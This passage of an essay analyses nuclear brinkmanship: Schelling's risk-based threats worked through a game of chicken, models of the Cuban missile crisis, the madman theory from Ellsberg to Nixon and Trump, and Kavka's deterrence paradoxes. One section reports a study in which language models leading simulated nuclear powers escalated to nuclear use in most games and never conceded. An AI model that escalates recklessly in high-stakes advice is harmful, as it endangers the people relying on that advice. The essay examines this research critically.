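| 10% | 18% | 100% |
| 25% | 18% | 67% |
| 33% | 18% | 44% |
| 50% | 18% | 22% |
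| 60% | 18% | 15%, so no risk is usable |

Threatening a certain crash is worthwhile for Ann only if t is below 2/11. If t is one third, throwing out the wheel gives her an expected payoff of −2.67 and a one-in-three chance of a crash. Loosening the wheel instead, so that p is 20%, raises her expected payoff to −0.27 and lowers the chance of a crash to about 7%. Once t passes 55%, any risk large enough to make an ordinary Ben swerve is too large to be worthwhile for Ann.

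Schelling had this kind of uncertainty in mind when he recommended threatening a risk. A government may have misjudged its enemy's motives, or the enemy may not control the allies who are causing the trouble. If the government has threatened certain war, it must then fight or be caught bluffing. If it has threatened a 5% chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding war. Avoiding war doesn't discredit the threat either, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette gives little reason to think the next will be safer.

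The loosened wheel is dangerous only if Ben refuses to yield, but compellence often needs a danger that is already under way and stops when the opponent complies. Schelling's ideal device for this is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, and each spin has a known chance of starting a total war. Nobody can stop the box until the enemy has met the demand.

Suppose Ann sets up a box with a 1% chance of causing a crash each day. If Ben is an ordinary player, he should give in straight away, because waiting adds risk and will never make Ann concede. If the box runs once before he can give in, Ann's expected payoff is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. But if Ben can't give in, the box keeps running until it destroys them both, so even a tiny daily risk is as deadly as throwing out the steering wheel.

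Ann could protect herself by giving the box an off switch, but Ben might then wait for her to use it. Suppose he knows that she will switch it off and concede after 20 days. The total risk over those days is 18.2%, just enough to make him give in at the start. If he hesitates for one day and survives, the remaining risk falls to 17.4%, and he does better to wait. Schelling warned that a risk that can be stopped may turn into a contest of nerves. The daily risk in such a contest has to rise to keep up the pressure.

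### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union spent thirteen days in a contest of this kind. American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and Kennedy saw the photographs on October 16. His advisers at first discussed only military attacks, but he chose a naval blockade, which took effect on October 24. He demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would.

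*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) rejects the simple explanation that Kennedy threatened nuclear war and Khrushchev gave in. If Khrushchev had foreseen that outcome, he would not have sent the missiles. A deliberate nuclear war was also too terrible for Kennedy to threaten credibly. The blockade was a much smaller step, but once it started, Kennedy did not fully control events. The navy mostly followed its standard procedures, although the defense secretary had told it to be gentler. On October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba because a local commander had interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace.

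People at the time disagreed widely about the danger. Ellsberg, a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Kennedy put it at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others say he later put it between one in three and even. Ellsberg eventually decided the higher figures were right, because he had not known then how far the leaders were losing control.

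Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of chicken with thirteen steps, one for each day. The payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for losing, as for Ann and Ben, and −C for a catastrophe, where C differs between leaders. Each leader knows his own C, but knows only that the other's was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. One leader in ten has a C below 1 and would rather have a war than lose, so he will never concede.

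Each day both sides choose whether to concede or defy. If both defy, a catastrophe occurs with a probability that neither can change. The probability is 1% on the first day, reaches Kennedy's 20% in the middle of the crisis and rises sharply on October 26 and 27. It reaches 100% on October 28, when the United States would have gone ahead with its invasion plans if Khrushchev had not conceded. Leaders with the highest C concede first, so a leader who is still defying late in the crisis reveals that he is tough.

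Suppose, for illustration, that only leaders with C below 1.8 are left on the last day, and let q be the chance that the other side concedes. Conceding gives an expected payoff of −(1 − q), and defying gives q − (1 − q)C. These are equal when C = 1/(1 − q), and leaders with a higher C concede. The other side reasons in the same way, so q is the share of the remaining leaders whose C is above this borderline. That makes 1 − q equal to C/1.8 at the borderline, which is the square root of 1.8, or about 1.34. Only about a quarter of the remaining leaders are above it, so both sides defy 56% of the time, even though catastrophe is certain if they do.

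With the full set of assumptions, Dixit and colleagues estimate a risk of disaster near 50% on Saturday, October 27, and near 60% over the whole crisis. They call their inputs guesses, and say that changing the upper limit on C to anything between 5 and 20 makes little difference. But the figure for Saturday depends directly on the probability they assigned to that day, and the 60% applies only to a crisis that lasts this long. In the model, a leader who gave up on October 22 would have had a C of about 4.3. There is less than a one in five chance that two leaders chosen at random would both be at least that tough, so most such crises would end within a week.

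The model also leaves out compromise. The Soviet leadership decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war. By October 25 it was willing to withdraw the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it kept looking for a better deal. Kennedy made that promise and privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. In the model, a government holding out for better terms counts as defying, just like one that would rather fight. This probably makes the estimates too high. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why a long crisis becomes harder to settle, since the leaders most afraid of war have already given way.

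Dixit and colleagues add that the opponent must expect the danger to end if they comply. After the crisis, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, still wanted to attack Cuba. If the Soviets had thought that Kennedy couldn't restrain him, they would have had less reason to back down. Ann would face the same problem if a 10% chance of a crash remained even after Ben swerved. Ben's expected payoff from swerving would fall to −1.9, and Ann would have to threaten a 26% risk of a crash, instead of 18%, to make him swerve.

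### Can leaders control the risk?

A more basic objection is that leaders can't choose a probability of war. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (*International Security*, 2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling left out the people who make the decisions. Even if a nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, nuclear war starts only if someone decides to respond with another. In their version of Schelling's cliff metaphor, a climber who slips usually lands on a ledge and can choose whether to go further down.

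This threatens Schelling's mechanism, because a perfectly rational leader would refuse to start a suicidal war after an accident just as he would before one. If both sides knew that, neither would fear an accident. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1985 that if escalation depends on an irrational act that nobody will commit, there is nothing to leave to chance.

Pauly and McDermott reply that real leaders may well commit such an act. They may panic, want revenge for a humiliation or mistake a false alarm for an attack. A subordinate may also act without permission. Neither side can be sure how the other will react, or even how it will react itself, so the danger is credible without anyone having to feign madness, even though both sides would prefer peace.

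Chance and choice both affected whether a Soviet submarine near the blockade line used a nuclear torpedo, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy, whose account Dixit and colleagues retell. American planes dropped flares to take photographs, and the captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered a dive and had the torpedo prepared. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who canceled the order. Nobody in Washington could have assigned a probability to these events in advance, since the Americans did not know about the torpedo.

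But leaders do not need an exact number. Ben's expected payoff falls in a straight line as p rises, so only his average estimate matters. If he thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, he should act as if it were 25%, and swerve. Ann's expected payoff is also a straight line in p, so she too can tolerate a good deal of uncertainty. She can start with a low risk, raise it slowly and watch how he responds, as Dixit and colleagues recommend. Kennedy did something similar in the second week of the crisis, when he consistently favored the mildest options his advisers discussed.

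This answers the objection that the risk is uncertain, but it is still a problem if leaders consistently underestimate the risk. Pauly and McDermott cite research suggesting that people at the top of hierarchies overestimate their control over events and that leaders are often overconfident. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe that the risk is half what it really is. Ben then gives way only if the real risk is above 36%, instead of 18%. If one Ben in three will never give way, Ann thinks a risk of up to 44% is worth running, and may actually run a risk of 89%.

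Raising the risk slowly may not solve this. Pauly and McDermott expect emotions to produce tipping points, where little seems to change until one event causes a sudden jump. A leader who has got through ten tense days might then wrongly take the calm as a sign that the risk is under control. Their objection is largely compatible with Schelling's explanation of how a threat can be credible, and even identifies a source of the danger. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that a government can safely set the danger at the level it wants.

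### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

McDermott (2026) argues that artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles increase time pressure and the danger that leaders will misjudge one another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a more extreme case, in which language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, led two rival nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

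On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action it had changed. These replacements, which occurred at least once in 86% of the games, work much like the die in Schelling's chess game.

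The models used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Payne counted 268 moves at or above the level of nuclear threats for which the opponent's reply could be observed, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move any of them made was to return to the starting position.

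Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It rarely used nuclear weapons in its four open-ended games against the other models, and lost all four. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, all under a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a random accident raised to all-out war. A few of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2's two cases as deliberate choices, but the main text repeatedly describes them as accidents.

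Shared risk did not make these players back down, but the simulation may not have given them enough reason to. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, even the ones that ended in all-out nuclear war, whereas a crash in chicken has none. Payne also says that the code does not specify what the players should maximize. If Ben's payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −10, Ann would need a risk above 67% to make him back down, and if a crash were no worse for him than losing, no risk would be enough. The models may have refused to concede because they were reckless about nuclear war, or because they were trying to win a game in which it was not so bad.

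Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the tournament can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Some of his other conclusions rest on very few games. He suggests that high credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that trusted each other's threats reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which he also rates as highly credible, played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. One game of each kind isn't enough to show that credibility made the difference.

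The models' training also probably included a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, so it is unsurprising that they discussed credibility and escalation in Schelling's terms, and their fluency is poor evidence that his theory is true of governments. Payne did not have people play the same game, so his results cannot show whether human leaders would have been more cautious. They do show that a model which looks restrained in one scenario can become very aggressive in another, which matters to any government that tests a model before using it for advice. Repeating the games with nuclear war described as more or less destructive would help show whether the models respond to risk as Schelling expected.

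## Seeming mad enough to carry out a threat

A player who uses a madman strategy builds a reputation for irrationality, so that opponents believe threats that a sane person would consider too dangerous to carry out. If Ann does this, she keeps her steering wheel and can turn it at any moment, but Ben gives way because he doubts she will use it sensibly.

Suppose Ben thinks that Ann is mad with probability m. A mad Ann will drive straight whatever happens, while a sane Ann will hold her course only until she sees that he won't yield. Ben then faces the same choice as with the loosened wheel, and should swerve if m is above 2/11, or about 18%. Ann therefore doesn't have to convince him that she is mad, because he does better by swerving even if he thinks there is an 80% chance that she is sane.

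If Ann throws out her steering wheel, she commits herself for only one encounter, because she can fit a new wheel the next day. But a reputation for madness follows her into other disputes, including those where she wants people to trust her.

### What counts as mad

Ann might reason perfectly well but want unusual things. If her payoff from swerving alone were −12 instead of −1, she would rather crash than swerve alone, and Ben could predict exactly what she would do. Most people would call her mad, even though she is rational in the game theorist's sense.

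She might instead have ordinary preferences but reason badly. If she is convinced, against all the evidence, that Ben will turn at the last moment, she drives straight because she thinks there is no danger. Or she might be unpredictable, deciding by mood, so neither she nor Ben knows beforehand what she will do.

Ben should respond differently depending on why Ann seems mad. If she has extreme preferences, he might persuade her to back down by offering her something else she wants. If she is mistaken, he might correct her if he can get her to listen. If she is unpredictable, his best hope may be to avoid making her angry.

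In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus groups bad reasoning and unpredictability as failures to weigh consequences, and contrasts both with extreme preferences. She also distinguishes leaders who seem mad only about certain issues or when provoked from leaders who seem mad all the time. This second distinction matters more for whether the strategy works.

### From Ellsberg to Nixon

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes wise to feign madness. Daniel Ellsberg applied the idea to nuclear threats in "The Political Uses of Madness", a public lecture he gave in Boston on March 26, 1959, four months after Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported another lecture in the series, on how each side was trying to threaten the other without committing itself to fight.

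Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who makes a demand and threatens a war that would be ruinous for both sides. A sane victim would dismiss this threat from a sane blackmailer, so the blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". He can seem to have abnormal payoffs, such as indifference to the damage of war, or seem unpredictable enough to be "at least 1% likely to do anything". With Ann and Ben's payoffs, a 1% chance is far too small to move Ben. It would be enough only if his payoff from a crash were below -199 instead of -10. A disaster that large relative to the other payoffs is plausible in a nuclear crisis but would be unusual in a traffic dispute.

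Schelling made similar remarks in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he observed that many attributes of rationality are handicaps in some conflicts. In *Arms and Influence*, he pointed out that people take fanatics and mental patients seriously when they threaten to kill themselves. McManus notes that Schelling did not define madness or distinguish its varieties. Kahn's "rationality of irrationality" was broader still. The journalist Jonathan Schell later credited that phrase to Schelling, adding to the confusion about who proposed what.

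The name "madman theory" comes from a 1978 memoir by H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. In Haldeman's account, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, couldn't be restrained when angry and had his hand on the nuclear button, and he predicted that Ho Chi Minh would then be in Paris within two days "begging for peace". The wording depends on Haldeman's memory, but documents from the time support the substance. *The Madman Myth* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) quotes a memorandum of March 1969 in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets should worry that the Americans "may get out of control". Nixon later told Kissinger to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

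Sechser and Fuhrmann say that Nixon's logic came directly from Schelling. The historian Jeffrey Kimball disagrees in *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* (History News Network). He argues that Schelling, Ellsberg and the other civilian strategists of the late 1950s analyzed and criticized the madman strategy, and he finds no evidence that any of them advocated it then. Kissinger warned in 1957 that deliberate ambiguity might encourage aggression, because an enemy could take it to mean that the United States would not resist. He changed his mind while working for Nixon.

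According to Kimball, Nixon learned the idea from politicians. As vice president he had watched Eisenhower and Dulles practice brinkmanship, and he admired Khrushchev for cultivating a rashness that "scared the hell out of people". Kimball traces threats of excessive force back to a Hittite king of the second millennium BC, who threatened to destroy a hostage-taker and his whole land.

Ellsberg's own account supports Kimball. He did not believe that he had influenced Nixon, and he told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. The idea could still have reached the White House through Kissinger, because Ellsberg had also spoken on blackmail and madness at Kissinger's Harvard seminar in 1959. But similar reasoning is weak evidence of borrowing, since a politician who has frightened people by losing his temper can work out why it worked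 without help from a game theorist.

### How a sane player profits from a few stubborn ones

If Ben already thinks there is more than an 18% chance that Ann is mad, a sane Ann only has to avoid correcting him. If he thinks the chance is lower, she has to give him new evidence of madness, and he will ask how often sane people fake the same behavior.

Suppose Ben starts with a 5% belief that Ann is mad. A mad Ann would certainly drink whisky at the wheel and shout at the sky, and a sane Ann would fake it with probability f. After seeing the performance, Ben should believe she is mad with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95f). This is above 2/11 only if f is below about 24%. If more than a quarter of sane drivers would put on the act, he should drive on anyway.

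Repeated encounters give a sane player more opportunity to seem mad. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied a firm with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the firm's owner then either starts a price war, which hurts both sides, or shares the market. In the last town a sane owner shares, because there is no later rival to deter. A price war in the town before would be pointless too, because the last rival knows the owner will share, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. An owner whom everybody knows to be sane therefore never fights, and every rival opens a shop.

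A very small doubt about whether the owner is sane changes this. Suppose each rival stays out if the chance of a price war is above 1/2, and that keeping out one rival is worth more to the owner than a price war costs. To stay out of the last town, a rival must think there is more than a 1/2 chance that the owner is someone who always fights. In the second-to-last town, a chance above 1/4 is enough, and the threshold halves again for each town before that. With 100 towns and a doubt of only 1%, the first 94 rivals stay out. They know that even a sane owner would fight them, because sharing the market once would reveal that the owner is sane and bring in all the later rivals. A sane owner therefore earns nearly as much as one who always fights, usually without a price war.

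Ann would find this harder to copy. Her payoff from a crash is 9 lower than from swerving, and she gains only 2 each time a later opponent swerves instead of making her swerve. A sane Ann would need five such wins to make up for a single crash, assuming she is well enough afterwards to benefit from them.

Ben can feign madness too. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analyzed negotiations in which each side might be a stubborn type that never accepts less than a fixed demand. Sane bargainers on both sides imitate the stubborn type and wait for the other to give up.

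Their result carries over to a contest like Schelling's roulette box, with a 1% risk of a crash each day until somebody yields. Suppose each driver has a 5% chance of being stubborn. Holding out for another day gives a sane driver a 1% chance of losing 10 instead of 1, an expected loss of 0.09. Winning is worth 2 more than yielding, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 4.5% chance of yielding that day. In equilibrium each side yields at this rate, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving up. The contest then lasts about ten days on average and ends in a crash about one time in ten. A sane driver's expected payoff is −1, the same as from surrendering on the first day.

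Ann does better if she is the more likely of the two to be stubborn. Each day that she holds out, Ben becomes surer that she will never yield. If both know that her chance of being stubborn is 10% and his is 5%, he would be certain about her after roughly 51 days, while she would need 67 to be certain about him. A sane Ben would never continue past the 51st day, which weakens his position from the start. In equilibrium he surrenders immediately half the time, and this raises a sane Ann's expected payoff from −1 to 0. Her gain comes from the difference between the two reputations, so if both sides work equally hard at seeming mad, neither gains an advantage and both still face the delay and the danger.

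In these models, a single retreat also destroys a player's reputation, because the stubborn type never yields and anyone who does must be sane. If people instead believe that Ann is unpredictable and refuses to swerve one time in five, they will not be surprised to see her swerve, and she can back down without losing her reputation.

### Anger as a natural commitment

Some people can make believable threats without acting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises, because anger makes people punish others even when they no longer gain by it, and gratitude makes people return favors even when they could get away with giving nothing back. Robert Frank, also an economist, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In his example, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A rational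 owner would let the matter drop, so a thief who knows the owner is rational can steal the briefcase safely. If the owner is known for flying into a rage and going to court regardless, the thief picks someone else, and the owner loses neither the briefcase nor the earnings.

For this to work, others must be able to recognize the temper before they provoke it, and calm people must find it hard to fake. Frank thought that facial expressions and tone of voice partly meet both conditions. But an owner who is truly prone to rage still loses his $300 if the thief strikes anyway, perhaps because the thief knows nothing about him.

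Formal models give the idea some support. McManus describes a 2017 model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff in which evolution can favor "irrationally tough" bargainers, who refuse low offers even when fighting is worse for them. In a 2015 model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo, a rational leader sometimes gains by pretending to be crazy. McManus cautions that both models depend on narrow definitions of madness. Acharya and Grillo's crazy player, for example, simply makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option.

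Experiments on negotiation suggest that visible anger can win concessions. Marwan Sinaceur of the business school INSEAD ran three, some face to face and some on computers, and found that people conceded more to a negotiator whose emotions kept changing than to one who stayed angry. He told INSEAD Knowledge that the changeable negotiator also seemed nicer. Participants in such studies lose little by walking away from a bad deal, and they face no risk that the angry person will start a war.

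### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Nixon tried something like the madman strategy in October 1969. American forces went on a secret nuclear alert for about two weeks. During the alert, 18 B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew towards the Soviet Union, turned back before reaching its airspace and circled near the border for several days. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that Nixon and Kissinger hoped to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions.

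The National Security Archive holds the order that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the bomber command. It called for measures that the Soviets could detect but that "should not be threatening". The first was to stop all training flights from October 13. It is hard to see how anyone could take such carefully measured steps as a sign that the president had lost self-control.

The commanders had little idea what they were supposed to convey. In *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, the Federation of American Scientists quotes General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as writing afterwards that he could not judge the operation's success because its objectives were unknown. On October 20, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the defense secretary's staff were still asking whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had noticed anything. Sagan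 and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found that when it suited their own organizations, officers resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked.

The Soviet ambassador reported to Moscow that Nixon showed "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam, but the CIA saw no sign of acute Soviet concern about the alert, and North Vietnam did not give way. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that the Soviets were confused at best and at worst thought the alert was a bluff. Sagan and Suri judge the operation ineffective and dangerous.

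The alert may not have been a test of the madman theory. The State Department historians who edited the classified record found "no definitive explanation" for it. They suggest that Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, whose border dispute with the Soviet Union had turned violent that year. American intelligence had reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. If so, the absence of Vietnamese concessions does not count against the theory. Kissinger's instructions about the ambassador fit the Vietnam explanation better, though Nixon could have had both aims.

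On either reading, the alert is weak evidence about what happens when an opponent believes a leader is mad, but better evidence that this belief is hard to create. A government has to act through thousands of people who follow procedures, and those procedures are more orderly when the weapons are more dangerous.

### Why yielding has to end the pressure

Suppose Ann succeeds completely, and Ben is sure that she is dangerous. He still has to believe that swerving will save him. If Ann is liable to ram people whatever they do, his expected payoffs are

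- driving straight: (1 − m)(+1) + m(−10) = 1 − 11m
- swerving: (1 − m)(−1) + m(−10) = −1 − 9m

Driving straight is better for every m below 1. If Ben's conduct has no effect on the danger, even a 90% chance that Ann is mad gives him no reason to yield.

A leader who has perfect self-control but always wants more causes a similar problem. If Ben expects Ann to make nine more demands after this one, he loses 10 by giving in to them all, as much as he would lose in a crash. He may prefer to fight now, before she grows stronger.

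McManus builds her predictions on this difficulty, and illustrates each with a leader whose opponents thought him mad.

| How the leader seems mad | Only on some issues, or when provoked | All the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Helpful: Hitler, 1938 | Harmful: Saddam Hussein, before the 2003 invasion |
| Fails to weigh consequences | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev, 1958–59 | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi, against Reagan |

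In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. The British foreign secretary called him a madman "for all practical purposes". Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, met him and saw no signs of insanity, but was certain that refusing him would mean war. Hitler also assured Chamberlain that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and British officials who favoured giving way said repeatedly that he wanted only to unite the Germans. Some probably exaggerated their confidence to win over colleagues, which suggests that the colleagues thought the point important. The reassurance could not work again after March 1939, when Hitler occupied Czech territory with few Germans in it, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland.

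Khrushchev's temperament frightened Western governments when he gave them six months to accept new arrangements in West Berlin. They did not think he wanted a war, but John Foster Dulles had described him as emotional, often drunk and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. British officials who met him in early 1959 feared that a firm answer would provoke him, and their government was willing to make concessions. Eisenhower was prepared to take that risk, and Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum that September. By then some American officials had decided that his moods were an act.

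In 2002, British intelligence described Saddam Hussein as a rational calculator with a huge appetite for power. McManus argues that because the Bush administration believed his ambition was limitless, it thought he was building forbidden weapons and could not be deterred from using them. If he would always want more, no concession on inspections could settle the matter. The administration was wrong about his weapons programs, but this did not help him, because his opponents acted on what they thought he was like.

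The cases fit the theory well, partly because McManus chose them to illustrate it. She acknowledges that Britain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938. The contrast between London and Washington over Berlin shows that the same apparent madness can sway one opponent but not another.

### Counting disputes and asking voters

McManus also studied many leaders together. She measured each leader's reputation for madness by how often news reports used words such as "crazy" about them, then tested whether that reputation predicted what happened the following year. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) corrected an error in her original measure of military power and published the revised results. One test uses 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of leaders to examine who started a military dispute with whom. The other uses 759 disputes that had already begun to examine whether the target responded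 with military action of its own.

Reputations for madness did not deter attacks. Other states were about 1.4 times as likely to start a dispute with a leader whom the press thought slightly mad as with one who had no such reputation, and a strong reputation had a considerably larger effect. That larger effect remained in tests that changed the cutoff for a strong reputation, left out American news sources, or controlled for how often a leader had recently bluffed.

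This could partly reflect what kind of leader acquires the reputation. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence the result most, and his opponents knew he had invaded Kuwait regardless of how newspapers described him. McManus controls for how many disputes a leader has recently started, but such controls cannot capture everything that makes a leader both alarming to journalists and a target for other governments.

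In disputes already under way, targets were more likely to fight back against a leader with a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation helped, however, if the leader's country held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military power. McManus attributes this to the problem of reassurance, arguing that a weak country whose leader seems a little mad is frightening enough to be worth giving in to, but not strong enough to come back and demand everything else. This explanation does not fit the corrected results for deterrence, in which a reputation for madness hurt weaker countries more.

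The finding about strong reputations is much less secure than the finding about deterrence. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness. The effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years instead of one, or leaves out quotations from the news reports. In an earlier version of the research, summarized for the LSE (2017), the corresponding result offered some support for the madman theory. The safest conclusion is that leaders with a reputation for madness get attacked more, and that whether the reputation helps them in a crisis depends on details they can hardly control.

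*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments, in which people read different versions of a story and their answers are compared. This method avoids the problem that real leaders with mad reputations differ from other leaders in many ways. The experiments found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries and significant disadvantages at home. Members of the public do not bear the consequences of their answers and may not react as a government would, so the evidence is stronger for the domestic disadvantages, which depend on voters' opinions.

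Domestic opposition can weaken the threat. If foreign governments expect voters or colleagues to restrain a leader, they have less to fear from the leader's temper. Nixon hid his madman strategy from the American public, and in 1973 he said privately that the political system would throw out any president who turned out to be a madman. But a show of madness meant only for foreigners is harder to make convincing, as the 1969 alert showed.

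### Trump's threats

President Trump has openly favored the strategy. He told an interviewer in 2016 that he did not want adversaries to know what he was thinking. In 2017, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, he rejected his trade representative's plan to give South Korea 30 days to make concessions and told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". An adviser reportedly kept him from leaving the trade agreement by taking the withdrawal letter from his desk before he could sign it.

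On the favorable reading, Trump's apparent madness is calculated and sometimes works. He claimed in 2019 that an approach others called crazy had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. After he announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower their trade barriers, and Britain agreed to limited concessions. Responsible Statecraft accepts that critics who give the strategy no credit go too far.

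It nevertheless predicts that the strategy will fail. Voters and businesses reacted badly, and Trump suspended most of the tariffs for 90 days before he had made any deals. He then cut the tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without getting any specific, substantive concession in return. If other governments had believed he would never back down, they now knew that he would. They might still have thought him unpredictable, since an unpredictable leader can back down one month and attack the next.

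The offers that followed the tariffs are not strong evidence for the madman theory either. A trade war is expensive, but a sane president can survive one. Because Trump had already imposed the tariffs, countries that wanted access to the American market had good reason to negotiate whether or not they thought he was mad.

His threats of force are closer to what Ellsberg had in mind, and scholars have mostly been skeptical of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann warned at the start of his first term that leaders who use nuclear threats to coerce others have almost always failed. *Do madman tactics work?*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, presents the political scientist Samuel Seitz's view that such tactics usually fail because it is hard to send a clear signal, make it believable and reassure the other side. In a talk at the business school CEIBS, McManus drew on surveys, experiments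 and her earlier data to argue that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so.

Both readings were still current during the 2026 conflict with Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) describes repeated announcements that peace was near, each followed by more military action. Critics thought the president had lost his grip on reality, but the article considers it possible that he was feigning irrationality, and doing openly and regularly what Nixon had done selectively and in secret. Iranian leaders could not easily tell which was true. Under Ellsberg's theory they did not need to, since a modest chance of real madness should have been enough to make them concede. Trump's larger difficulty was that each attack after an announcement of peace gave them less reason to think that conceding would end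 the attacks.

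## Whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Suppose that Ann still has her steering wheel, nobody else is watching, and Ben can always tell whether she means what she says. She sincerely tells him that she will not swerve if he drives at her, but he does so anyway. She now gets −10 if she keeps her word and they crash, or −1 if she swerves. Game theorists who solve the game backwards assume that a rational Ann will swerve, which is why subgame perfection rules out threats like hers. Some philosophers have argued that she could rationally drive straight on.

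Their case starts from what she could expect beforehand. If she makes no threat, Ben drives at her, and she swerves and loses 1. If she makes a sincere threat and it works, he leaves her alone and she gets 0. If the threat fails, which happens with probability f, she carries it out and gets −10. Her expected payoff is then −10f, which is better than −1 as long as f is below 1/10. (The earlier limit for threatening a certain crash was 2/11, because a successful threat then won her +1 instead of 0.)

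If threats fail 5% of the time, her plans compare as follows.

| Ann's plan | Expected payoff beforehand | Payoff if Ben drives at her |
|---|---|---|
| Make no threat, and swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Threaten sincerely, and carry it out | −0.5 | −10 |
| Threaten sincerely, and swerve if it fails | −0.05 | −1 |

Ann can't adopt the last plan, although it looks best. If she is planning to swerve, her threat isn't sincere, and Ben will see that and drive at her. She can only choose between the first two plans. The second is better in advance, but once Ben has ignored her threat, carrying it out leaves her 9 worse off than swerving would.

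### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) described the nuclear version of this problem. He imagined a superpower that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, since leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered it, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

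Kavka asked whether it could be right to form such an intention. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, pointed out that this is one of two paradoxes with the same structure. The other is about rationality, in the sense of serving whatever ends a person happens to have. Ann's problem is of this second kind, and in her case the argument has three premises:

1. Ann does best in advance by forming the intention to carry out her threat.
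2. If the threat fails, she will do worse by carrying it out, and she knows this from the start.
3. A rational person cannot intend to do something that she knows she will have conclusive reason not to do.

A rational Ann therefore cannot form the intention that would serve her best, but a vengeful Ann could, because she would want to punish Ben no matter how much it harmed her.

The third premise is the least obvious, because it seems that Ann could promise herself that she won't swerve. Kavka replied that she would only be trying to form the intention. Even if she ended up disposed to drive on, that disposition would not be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to come from the agent's view of the reasons for acting. People sometimes act for no reason, but doing so is irrational when there is a strong reason not to act.

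He traced the difficulty to the fact that an intention is part of two acts. It completes the act of deciding and begins the act of carrying out the decision. Usually both acts serve the same purpose, so it doesn't matter which one we use to judge the intention. But they serve different purposes when, for example, a small country deters an invasion by being ready to fight a suicidal war.

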